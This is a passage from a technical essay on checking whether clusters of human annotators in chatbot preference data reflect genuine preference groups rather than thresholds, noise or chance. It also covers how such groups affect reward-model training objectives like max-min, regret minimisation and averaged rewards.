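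| Annotators | Individual layers only | With gender groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

None of these differences was significant, and the same was true for groups based on age, education and sexual orientation. If the demographic groups had beaten the baseline but not the shuffled groups, the extra layers would have been the likely reason. If a clustering beats shuffled groups, its members have something in common, but that could still be how strictly they rate, so the clustering must also beat the shared model with personal thresholds and noise scales.

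If models of individual annotators predict much better than the group models, the members of each group differ a great deal among themselves. If they predict worse, the result is less informative, because 20 comparisons are too few to train a good individual model. A better test is to fit each annotator's model to their own choices twice, starting once from the group's average and once from the whole population's. If starting from the group's average gives no better predictions, group membership adds nothing to what the annotator's own choices already show.

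*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) scores each person's held-out choices with three models, one fitted to that person, one to a randomly chosen other person, and one to everybody. If everyone has the same preferences, the first two should do about equally well, since both are fitted to small samples. Suppose the personal model gets 60% right, the other person's 56%, and the one fitted to everybody 62%. The 4-point gap between the first two is evidence that people differ, but a developer would still predict better with the model fitted to everybody. A developer can run the same test on groups by scoring each group's choices with its own model and the other group's, provided that both models had similar amounts of training data.

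### Two clusters that predict well

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested clusters on people whose ratings hadn't been used to form them. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings. To form clusters, the researchers started with 100 profiles and searched for the few that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned to the profile that fitted them best. They then assigned new people to clusters using some of their ratings and predicted the rest.

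Sorensen and colleagues measured how much the decoder's held-out log-loss fell when it received information about the person. In DICES, where 160 people rated conversations for toxicity, two clusters preserved 60% of the improvement that came from showing the decoder the person's own past ratings. In OpinionQA, a survey of about 10,000 Americans, two clusters preserved 51%. With eight clusters, the predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for each person. They suggest that most people in these datasets may fall into one of very few "modes".

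A continuum of preferences could produce much the same pattern. Splitting a single bell curve into two groups preserves 64% of its variance, and splitting it into eight preserves about 97%. Log-loss isn't variance, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but we should expect a steep improvement from the first few clusters whether or not there are separate types.

The baseline is also weak, because a decoder with no information about the person is a pooled model. The two DICES profiles may differ only in strictness. One includes "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Strong reaction to overt negativity", and Sorensen and colleagues interpret the difference as overall sensitivity to toxicity. People who share one ranking but apply different thresholds would produce the same difference. With four clusters, the profiles start to mention context and intent, which a single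 threshold can't represent. Comparing the clusters with a decoder given only each person's strictness could show whether those distinctions are real.

### Transfer to other formats and topics

The quickest way to check for a difference in thresholds is to change the response format. If two clusters came from ratings or yes-or-no labels, the developer can ask their members to compare pairs of the same items. A person's general threshold applies equally to both items in a pair, so it cancels out, and clusters that differ only in strictness should make similar choices. If they still choose differently, strictness isn't the whole explanation.

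Testing a group on other topics shows how general its preference is. Suppose a developer forms two groups from comparisons of travel advice, and one seems to prefer short answers. If its members also prefer short answers about cooking and job applications, "prefers short answers" is a fair description. If they don't, the original difference isn't necessarily spurious. The preference may be specific to travel, or the grouping may reflect something about the travel prompts. Some preferences shouldn't be expected to transfer, since people who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion needn't disagree about recipes.

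When each annotator has made few comparisons, even a preference that holds across all topics will seem to transfer imperfectly. Suppose half the annotators choose the short answer with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3, whatever the topic. Across annotators, the share of short answers in ten travel comparisons will have a correlation of only 0.66 with the share in ten cooking comparisons, because chance affects both. This correlation should therefore be compared with the correlation between two separate sets of ten travel comparisons. If that is also about 0.66, the preference has transferred fully.

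Carelessness usually transfers between topics too, since someone who doesn't read the travel answers probably won't read the cooking answers either. The developer should therefore check whether the cluster's preferences transfer or only its carelessness. A careless cluster will show weak preferences on every topic, but its majority shouldn't reliably favour the answer that most other people reject.

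With labels, a developer can estimate a separate threshold for each topic. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) similarly fit a Rasch model to the posts about each of eight social groups, giving every annotator eight scores. Such a score would measure ability in an exam, but these posts had no answer key, so the paper interprets it as a tendency to apply the hate label. An annotator who scores high on all eight may just apply the label readily. One who scores high only on posts about a particular group is more likely to hold a view about that group, or to know more about the insults used against it.

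### Membership over time

A developer can also collect new judgements some weeks later, cluster them without looking at the original groups, and see whether the same people end up together. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, measures this by counting pairs of annotators:

ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs who share a cluster both times, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs who share a cluster each time. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. How the algorithm numbers the clusters doesn't affect the index.

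Suppose ten annotators form two clusters of five in March, and by June one person from each cluster has moved to the other. Ten people make 45 pairs, of which 20 share a cluster in March and 20 in June. The four people who stayed in each cluster make 6 pairs, so T is 12. We would expect 20 × 20 / 45, or 8.9, by chance. The index is (12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9) = 0.28, which may seem low when 80% of the annotators stayed where they were.

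Short records lower the index further. Suppose two large groups of equal size choose the short answer with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If each clustering uses five comparisons per annotator and splits people by majority choice, it misplaces 16% of annotators, and the expected index is only 0.21 even though nobody's preferences have changed. With 21 comparisons per annotator, the expected index is about 0.8. A developer should therefore split the March answers in half, cluster each half, and compare the index between the halves with the index between March and June records of the same length. If both are around 0.5, time has made little difference. If the index is 0.5 between the March halves but 0.05 between March and June, the original clusters probably reflected something temporary, such as a batch of prompts, a set of instructions or a passing mood.

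It also helps to see who moved between clusters. If most of them were close to the boundary in March, the developer may have divided a continuum, and small changes were enough to carry people across. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference is stable over time, stays the same when the wording changes, predicts what people do, and fits their related attitudes. Stability over time alone can't establish a preference, since strict annotators tend to stay strict. The index also doesn't measure what the clusters prefer, so the developer should check that each one still favours the same kind of answer.

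### Whether a question means the same thing in both groups

Annotators who understand "helpful" differently can pass all the tests described so far, and any check of individual consistency. For this problem, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning analysis, which tests for questions that two groups answer differently even when they agree about everything else the questionnaire measures.

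The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and Boudol analysed, is a suitable setting. Its ten questions include whether a comment is insulting, humiliating or dehumanizing. Seventy of the comments have more than 200 annotations each, so members of two clusters would often have judged the same comment. Suppose a developer has two such clusters and wants to know whether they understand "humiliating" in the same way. With the answers simplified to yes and no, the test has five steps:

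1. Set aside the question about humiliation and add up the same annotator's answers to the other nine questions about the comment.
2. Sort the ratings into bands by this total, so that each band contains ratings from both groups that are about equally severe overall.
3. Within each band, calculate each group's odds of saying yes, which are the share of yes answers divided by the share of no answers.
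4. Divide one group's odds by the other's. A ratio of 1 means that the question works in the same way for both groups in that band.
5. Combine the ratios across bands.

The following figures are invented, with 100 ratings from each group in each band.

| Total on the other nine questions | Group 1 says yes | Group 2 says yes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 18% | 2.0 |
| Middle | 40% | 57% | 2.0 |
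| High | 75% | 86% | 2.0 |

Group 2's odds of calling a comment humiliating are twice group 1's, even when both judge it equally severely on the other nine questions. General strictness can't explain this, because a strict annotator would also have a lower total on those questions and so fall in a lower band. If the 600 ratings were independent, the difference would be about three and a half standard errors from zero. One annotator may have supplied several ratings, though, so it is safer to shuffle whole annotators between the groups and see how often a ratio this large appears. The test should also use comments that the developer didn't use to form the clusters.

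In the usual statistical model, an answer equals an intercept, plus a loading times the quality being measured, plus noise. A constant ratio across bands suggests that the groups have different intercepts, so one group says yes at a lower level of humiliation. A ratio that changes from band to band suggests different loadings, so the answer is more closely tied to the underlying quality in one group than in the other. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), which is about giving personality tests to language models, explains that metric invariance requires only equal loadings, while strong invariance is stricter. If the loadings differ, it is doubtful that the question measures the same quality in both groups.

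Testing all ten questions at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. The developer should correct for this or require the result to appear twice. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), which compares families of language models instead of people, counts an item as stable only if it is among the 20% with the largest differences in both halves of the data. About 4% of items would meet this rule by chance, so it reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them.

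A significant result doesn't show why the groups differ. Group 2 may use the word "humiliating" more broadly, or its members may care more about humiliation. A null result doesn't rule out a difference, because the method assumes that most of the other questions mean the same thing to both groups. If group 2 reads all ten more broadly, its totals rise too, and the difference disappears from the test. An earlier model in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) estimated each annotator's severity separately from the comments and questions, with a reliability of 94%. Severity can therefore be a very stable trait, but the estimate doesn't show whether an annotator is strict or understands the questions narrowly.

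In most preference datasets, annotators judge only which answer is better, so there is nothing to match them on. A developer can add a few narrower questions. In the earlier example of someone whose dog has died, these could be which answer is more informative, which is more supportive, which is more helpful, and which the annotator would rather receive. If the clusters agree on everything except "helpful", they probably differ in how they use that word. If they also differ on which answer they would rather receive, the case for a preference group is much stronger.

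### Reasons and stated values

Evidence from outside the judgements is useful because the clustering algorithm never used it. A developer can ask annotators what they want from a chatbot before they begin, or ask them to explain some of their choices. If members of one cluster often write that lists are easier to follow, and members of the other that lists feel impersonal, a difference in strictness is unlikely to explain the clusters. People don't always know why they chose something, so a lack of matching reasons is weaker evidence against a group than matching reasons are for one.

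Sorensen and colleagues found two clusters in OpinionQA, one made up almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of self-described liberals, although the algorithm had no access to these descriptions. This is good evidence that the clusters reflect shared opinions. It is also the easiest case, because the survey asks about political opinions, and describing oneself as conservative is close to answering another of its questions.

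### What demographics can show

Mohammadi and colleagues checked whether their three English clusters of tweet annotators were related to gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. They used chi-squared tests, which compare the number of people with each trait in each cluster with the number expected if trait and cluster were unrelated. None of the results was significant. The researchers conclude that demographic groups couldn't replace the clusters, which is reasonable, since knowing someone's gender or age would evidently tell a developer little about their cluster.

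This null result doesn't show whether the clusters are perspectives. People of every age and country may disagree about how readily to call a remark sexist, so a real preference group can be unrelated to all five variables. So can clusters that come from chance, carelessness or the batch of tweets. The dataset had 174 men and 174 women in 58 blocks of six. If the organisers put three men and three women in every block, which would produce exactly these totals, then clusters that followed the blocks would automatically be balanced by gender.

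The tests could also have missed moderate differences. By a rough calculation, the smallest cluster, which has 49 members, would have to be about 70% women or 70% men for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. This matters little for gender, because the researchers report that every cluster was close to balanced, but it matters more for variables with many categories, such as country. A significant result would also have been ambiguous, because people from different countries may understand a question differently or see different translations of it.

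Other studies also find that demographics predict individual judgements poorly. Sorensen and colleagues found that the four DICES clusters were spread almost evenly across every demographic group, and that two clusters predicted ratings better than country, the best single demographic variable. Using all the demographic variables together improved predictions only slightly, and generally not significantly, in every dataset except OpinionQA, where the variables included political affiliation.

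Orlikowski and colleagues relate such results to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. If 55% of women and 45% of men prefer one answer, a large enough survey will show a highly significant difference, but someone who guesses from gender alone will be right only 55% of the time. Their models also used each annotator's own labels, which may already have contained any information demographics could add. They caution that they tested one attribute at a time, that all their annotators lived in the United States, and that combinations such as gender and education might matter more.

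*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a later paper by Orlikowski and other colleagues, found that fine-tuning language models with annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their judgements. Fine-tuning with individuals' own annotations improved predictions by a relatively large margin. Developers who want to know what someone prefers should therefore ask for a few of that person's judgements before asking for demographic details. Demographics are still worth recording, because developers can use them to check whether a system serves some groups badly.

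### Finding features that people can read

Most of these tests are easier to interpret if the developer can say what a group seems to prefer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method, WIMHF, for finding such preferences without choosing a list of candidates in advance. It has three steps:

1. Turn the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for any pair.
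2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the answers. Keep the description only if it matches the feature on 300 other pairs.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which answer won from each feature, while controlling for the difference in length.

The first two steps show what a dataset can measure, which limits the groups it can reveal. Neither step uses anyone's choices. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to hold conversations about values. But PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to reflect diverse values, and they differed more in content. A group that dislikes evasive answers might therefore be easy to find in PRISM but undetectable in Community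 Alignment, where few pairs would test that preference.

In the third step, preferences often conflicted between datasets. In LMArena, where visitors to a website vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. If a developer merged these datasets and clustered the judgements, the clusters might just match the source datasets. The people in each dataset may want different things, but the prompts, answers and instructions differ too. The developer can't separate these causes without annotators who took part in more than one dataset.

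Community Alignment has annotator identifiers, so Movva and colleagues could also measure how much people differed on each feature. They modeled each annotator's weight on a feature as a draw from a bell curve and estimated the curve's average and standard deviation. Annotators disagreed most, by far, over prose and lists. The average weight on prose was −0.37, so most people preferred lists. The standard deviation was 0.42, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred prose. A bell curve with this average and spread has about 19% of its area above zero, so the estimate doesn't imply a separate group who prefer prose.

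Differences in noise scale probably explain some of the variation. If annotators differed only in noise scale, the features with the strongest average effects would vary most between people, and Movva and colleagues' results partly fit that pattern. The five features that varied most had average weights of 0.25 to 0.39 in absolute value, while the five that varied least had weights of 0.07 or less. But noise scale alone can't explain the result for prose. Direct, practical suggestions had an average weight of 0.39, about the same size as the weight for prose, but a standard deviation of only 0.22. If only noise scale differed, the standard deviations for these two features should have been nearly equal.

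The researchers then tested whether personal weights improved predictions. They fitted a shared model to the annotators who had made the fewest judgements. For each of the others, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust only the weight on prose, then predicted the choices in the remaining conversations. With 16 conversations, personal weights raised AUC, a measure of how well a model separates comparisons an answer wins from those it loses, by 1.1%. The gain is small but statistically significant, and it comes from a single feature that many comparisons don't involve. Comparing this personalized model with one that multiplies all of an annotator's weights by one personal number would show how much of the gain came from taste and how much from noise scale.

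Two further checks make the features more credible. The researchers split the annotators into two halves and estimated how much the people in each half varied on 31 features. The two rankings of features by variation had a correlation of 0.77, so people within each half disagreed about much the same things. The researchers also had a language model compare the features with annotators' written reasons. At least one of the four active features matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. They told the model to ignore direction, so a match shows that the annotator mentioned the subject, but not that the method correctly identified which way it affected the choice.

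The p-values that Movva and colleagues report for demographics need more caution. For example, they found that the effect of cultural or spiritual reflections on annotators' choices varied with political leaning, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³. But the two regressions they compared have no term for the individual annotator, so a few people with strong tastes could make a demographic group look distinctive if each made hundreds of choices. Shuffling political labels between annotators, while keeping each annotator's choices together, would give a fairer test.

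A readable description can also be wrong. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, as when someone asked for help building a website. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The best way to check a description is to write new pairs that differ only in the described feature, such as the same advice as a list and as prose, and show them to members of every group.

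The table matches the main rival explanations for a cluster with the tests most likely to expose them.

| Rival explanation | Useful test | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, or the effect of training extra models | Null-model simulation; random groups of the same sizes | Simulated or random groups do as well |
| Different thresholds | Compare pairs instead of rating items; shared model with personal thresholds | The groups choose alike, or the shared model predicts as well |
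| Different noise scales | Shared model with personal noise scales; reversal test | The shared model predicts as well and no reversals persist |
| Answers without a preference behind them | Repeated items; reclustering later answers | Annotators contradict themselves and membership changes |
| Different prompts or working conditions | The same new items for everyone, under the same conditions | The difference disappears |
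| Different readings of the question | Differential item functioning; narrower questions | The groups differ on one word but want the same answers |
| A preference limited to one topic | Transfer to topics where a general preference should apply | The groups differ only on the original topic |
| A continuum of preferences | Continuous model on held-out choices | It predicts as well as separate types |

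## Deciding what to do with the groups

A developer usually has to train a model before it is clear from the tests what the groups are. The main choices are to pool everyone's data, train a separate model for each group, train one model that balances the groups, give each user a position on a continuum, or collect more data first.

The harm a false group does depends on how the developer uses the groups. If a developer splits annotators with identical preferences into two equal halves and trains a model for each, the standard error of every estimate rises by about 41%, but users of either model still get roughly what they want. If the developer trains one model to protect the worse-off half, a false group can change everyone's answers. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence to let a group influence everyone's chatbot than to offer that group an optional setting.

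Pooling has the opposite risk of ignoring the preferences of a real minority. In experiments with simulated annotators, Chakraborty and colleagues trained chatbots on a single reward model and had GPT-4 compare them with the chatbot they had started from. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, the trained chatbot won 55% of comparisons by the larger group's standards but 45% by the smaller group's, averaged over three datasets, so training had made it worse for the smaller group. A chatbot trained to protect the worse-off group won 57% by both standards. Each win rate in a single dataset is based on 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points, but the smaller group gained in all three datasets.

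### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' objective, called max-min, chooses the chatbot that makes the lowest group reward as high as possible:

maximize (lowest average reward of any group − β × KL)

KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from the base model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. In each round, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward and trains the chatbot on the reward model of the group with the lowest average, regardless of that group's size.

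Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best chatbot minus the reward it gets from the shared one. The method assumes that the clustering step has identified the groups correctly.

A careless cluster shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model for a large group scores A at 2 and B at 0. Another cluster consists of 20 careless annotators who each compared the two answers once, and 11 of them happened to pick B. Their reward model has a gap of log(11/9), or 0.2, in favour of B, and scores A at −0.1 and B at 0.1. Ignore the penalty for now, and let p be the probability that the shared chatbot gives answer A. The average rewards are

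large group: 2p

careless cluster: −0.1p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 − 0.2p

As p rises, the first reward rises and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Setting 2p = 0.1 − 0.2p gives p = 0.1/2.2, or about 4.5%. The chatbot therefore gives B more than 95% of the time, although everyone prefers A. Compared with always giving A, this policy gives the large group 1.91 fewer points of reward and the careless cluster 0.19 more.

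The large group's best possible reward is 2 and the cluster's is 0.1, so their regrets are

large group: 2 − 2p

careless cluster: 0.1 − (0.1 − 0.2p) = 0.2p

The larger regret is smallest where 2 − 2p = 0.2p, so p = 2/2.2, or 91%. Minimizing regret does much better here because the cluster's scores are close together, so it has little to lose from either answer. Neither result would change if the large group had 10,000 members.

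### Zero points, units and the base model

The max-min result also depends on an arbitrary choice, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which group looks worst off. The table shows how often each objective gives answer A under different ways of normalizing the scores.

| Convention for each group's scores | Large group (A, B) | Careless cluster (A, B) | Max-min reward | Min-max regret |
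|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2, 0 | −0.1, 0.1 | 4.5% | 91% |
| Worse answer at 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0.2 | 9% | 91% |
| Average at 0 | 1, −1 | −0.1, 0.1 | 50% | 91% |
| Better answer at 0 | 0, −2 | −0.2, 0 | 91% | 91% |
| Range from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50% | 50% |

Added constants don't affect regret because they cancel when one reward is subtracted from another, but changes of unit do, as the last row shows. If a developer gave every group the same reward range for fairness, the careless cluster's tiny gap would count as much as the large group's strong preference.

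In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) turn the problem of constants into a general objection to max-min. They consider rules that compute an answer's overall score only from the groups' scores for that answer, and that rank answers the same way whatever constant a developer adds to each group's scores. They prove that, under mild conditions, any such rule must use a weighted sum of the groups' scores, which rules out taking the minimum. The proof doesn't cover min-max regret, which also uses each group's best alternative.

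The penalty for leaving the base model softens the max-min result. Suppose the base model gives A and B equally often. The careless cluster is the worse-off group whenever p is above 4.5%, so max-min training balances that cluster's reward against the penalty, and the best p satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.2/β

as long as this p is above 4.5%. With β = 0.1 the chatbot gives A 12% of the time, and with β = 1 it gives A 45% of the time. Min-max regret gives 92% and 84%, using Chidambaram and colleagues' definition, in which each group's own best chatbot is subject to the same penalty. If the base model already gave A 90% of the time, max-min with β = 1 would reduce this only to 88%. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from a spurious group, but it also limits how far training can move towards what real groups want.

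Chidambaram and colleagues report that their method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 with a single pooled model to 1.73 on the simulated national polls, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the artificial personalities. They calculated regret for the groups that their own clustering found, so these results can't show whether those were the right groups to protect. The personality data contained three types of annotator but the results list four groups, so at least one group wasn't a separate type, yet it was as eligible for protection as the others.

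### Averaging the groups' rewards

Shirali and colleagues recommend maximizing the average reward across annotators. In the careless-cluster example, this objective selects A unless the cluster makes up more than 91% of annotators. But it also gives less protection to a real minority. The researchers accept that the choice of objective is a social and political question. A policymaker might, for example, want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

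Ordinary training on pooled comparisons doesn't maximize the average reward. The researchers give an example with three equally common types of reader, who score summaries as follows:

| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but the pooled model ranks them first because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others. The objection to this ranking is that it doesn't account for how much each reader cares, though some people may think it is a reasonable compromise.

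Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. With two comparisons from the same person, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary between people and use that to correct DPO. The usual formula treats the average annotator as if they were everybody. The correction adds a term for the variation:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gaps

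Here σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends at that point. In a small simulation with three types of annotator, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward. The developer doesn't have to sort annotators into groups to use the correction, so it is useful when linked records exist but the groups are doubtful.

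The most demanding plan is to have every type of annotator judge every pair. Training can then reach the right answer given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The researchers prove that, with more than three types, no training loss of the same general form can use the other pairs and still reach the right answer.

They tested this plan by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations labelled by three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. With anonymous labels, the reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a chatbot trained with DPO agreed on 67.4%. With labels from every type, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. The gain of 4.3 points is worthwhile, but the labels would be expensive to collect from people, because the researchers repeatedly sampled a choice from each type until all three matched.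 If the types picked A with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, this would take about 19 labels per pair on average.

Shirali and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons that train one final chatbot. This takes more computation, but it limits the influence of a small spurious group. If the careless cluster made up 10% of annotators, the average gap between A and B would fall from 2 to 1.78, and A would still win easily.

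### When training exaggerates a group

Training separate models avoids these trade-offs, but the models can become more extreme than the people they represent. Mohammadi and colleagues trained one model for each of their three clusters of tweet annotators. After ordinary fine-tuning, the English models for the high- and low-threshold clusters called 21.4% and 64.6% of test tweets sexist, close to the clusters' own rates of 21.5% and 63.5%. After the researchers applied DPO, with each cluster's own label as the preferred answer, the models' rates moved to 1.5% and 95.3%. The same thing happened in Spanish and with another base model, where the rates ended at 0% and at least 99.7%.

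The cause was that the researchers trained with DPO only on tweets on which the clusters disagreed. In the earlier example, a strict and a lenient cluster ranked 100 tweets in the same order but called 22 and 64 of them sexist, so they disagreed on 42. The strict cluster said "no" to all 42. The training data leaves out the 22 tweets that it called sexist, so a model can fit every example by saying "no" to everything, and its DPO loss keeps falling as it becomes more certain. The middle cluster said "no" to some of the disputed tweets and "yes" to others, which probably explains why its model stayed close to the majority.

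Strengthening the penalty for leaving the starting model, by raising β from 0.1 to 0.5, only reduced the share of tweets on which the three models disagreed from 94% to 72.5%. Adding examples on which the clusters agreed worked much better, reducing the share to 34.5% and bringing the two extreme yes rates back to 22.8% and 55.0%. The fine-tuning mix already had a similar shared signal, with 30% coming from tweets on which the clusters agreed and 20% carrying the overall majority's label. Without these examples, the yes rates were 12.9% and 71.6%, so even ordinary fine-tuning overshot somewhat.

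Mohammadi and colleagues also tried a "team reward", which gives each model some credit when the three models' majority vote matches the annotators' majority. They argue that this is another way to keep the models calibrated, but their own selection rule casts doubt on that. The reward for each sampled label is

(1 − α) × match with own cluster + α × match between the two majorities

where each match counts as 1 or 0, and the researchers keep samples with a reward of at least 0.5. If α is below 0.5, a sample passes only if it matches its own cluster, whatever the team does. Their preferred value was 0.17, so the team reward had no effect on which samples they kept. With α at 0, the models disagreed on only 43% of tweets. A more likely explanation for the improvement is that this method also trained on tweets where the clusters agreed.

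Good results for the combined system can hide the problem. In one Spanish experiment, the models trained with DPO produced the best majority vote of any version, because one extreme model nearly always answered "yes", another answered "no", and the middle model's answer decided the vote. A developer should therefore compare each group's model with new judgements from that group. The same kind of exaggeration could happen with chatbots. If a group likes somewhat shorter answers, and its training data contain only comparisons in which it chose the shorter answer, its chatbot may become too terse to be useful.

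### When screening removes a minority

A developer worried about clusters of careless annotators may want to remove unusual or inconsistent annotators before training, but this can remove a real minority. The table compares two simple screens. The agreement screen removes anyone who matches the majority's choice on fewer than 10 of 20 comparisons. The repeat screen asks each person to judge 20 pairs again and removes anyone who gives the same answer fewer than 12 times. The calculation assumes people don't remember their first answers.

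| Annotator | Chance of removal by agreement screen | Chance of removal by repeat screen |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the majority's answer 80% of the time | 0.1% | 16% |
| Picks the minority's answer 80% of the time | 99.7% | 16% |
| Picks the minority's answer 60% of the time | 76% | 69% |
| Picks at random | 41% | 75% |

The agreement screen removes nearly all of a clear minority and keeps most of the people who answer at random. The repeat screen treats a minority the same as the majority if their preferences are equally strong, but it removes most people with weak preferences. If members of a minority are less sure of their answers, perhaps because the prompts rarely concern them, even this screen will reduce their share of the data.

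Ghafouri and colleagues would handle each of their four types of response differently, for example by downweighting non-attitudes and improving questions that lead people to construct preferences on the spot. This is better than a single rule for all responses, but it depends on classifying responses correctly. They haven't tested whether filtering or downweighting improves reward models. Their filter flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels, but that doesn't show that the new labels are better.

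Excluding particular items is easier to justify than excluding people. Dropping everyone's ratings of "Hello" loses little, but dropping everyone who rated it inconsistently also loses their views on politics and medicine. Removing a person makes sense if they repeatedly choose random words over a sensible answer.

Downweighting is a milder remedy, since it keeps a person's judgements in the data but reduces their influence. The weight should depend on how consistently the person answers repeated questions. If it depends on how well a shared reward model predicts their answers, careful members of a minority will look unreliable because the model has learned the majority's preferences. Under max-min, giving every member of a careless cluster the same lower weight does not reduce the cluster's influence, because its fitted scores stay the same and the objective ignores its total weight.

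Asking annotators again is usually the best option when a group might be real, because it provides new information. If 1,000 annotators have each made 20 comparisons, asking 50 whose grouping is in doubt to make 20 more adds only 5% to the total number of comparisons. The new questions should include repeated pairs, clearer wording, and some of the pairs on which the suspected group seemed to reverse the majority's choice. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how few repeated items would improve the data.

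### Matching the response to the evidence

| What the tests suggest | Sensible choice | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, in a dataset large enough to detect them | Pool everyone | Missing a very small minority |
| No clear result, in a small dataset | Pool for now and collect longer records | Mistaking weak evidence for agreement |
| Different thresholds only | One model, with adjustable cutoffs for labelling tasks | Ignoring a value behind the threshold |
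| Different noise scales only | One model with personal noise scales | Confusing weak preferences with carelessness |
| Differences due to wording, batches or unstable answers | Ask the same people again under common conditions | Removing people who had a real preference |
| Lasting preferences on a continuum | Give each user a position | Having too little data on new users |
| Distinct preference groups, with users who can choose a model | Separate models with some shared training data | Exaggerating the differences |
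| Distinct preference groups, with one model for everyone | Average reward, or min-max regret to protect small groups | Giving a spurious group too much influence |

Personal positions have an advantage when the evidence for groups is weak. If someone's few comparisons produce a poor estimate, the error mainly affects that person's own answers, and the developer can keep it small by starting everyone near the population average. Personal positions don't help when one decision has to apply to everyone, such as whether to remove a post. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may also be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

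If a developer trains one model for several groups, a simple precaution is to train it again without the most doubtful group. If the model's answers change a lot, it is worth collecting more data to find out whether that group is real. If they hardly change, the developer can leave that undecided.

Anyone who publishes a clustering of annotators should give readers enough information to judge these choices for themselves. A useful report would include:

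- the number of annotators, the number of judgements from each, how many items they shared, and how the researchers assigned prompts and batches;
- the exact question and response format, including the order of the answers;
- every set of features, clustering method and value of K that the researchers tried, including K = 1 where possible;
- the results of the same procedure on simulated data without groups, and the smallest group it could reliably detect;
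- the size of each cluster, the uncertainty in its membership, and how many members stay together when the researchers cluster new judgements;
- each cluster's thresholds, noise scales and consistency on repeated items;
- held-out predictions compared with random groups, a continuous model, and a shared model with personal thresholds and noise scales;
- examples of preferences that reverse between clusters and still reverse in new data;
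- the number of annotators whom the researchers removed or downweighted, the reasons, and the results with those people included;
- for any trained model, the objective, the zero point and units of the rewards, the penalty for leaving the base model, and a comparison with new judgements from each group.
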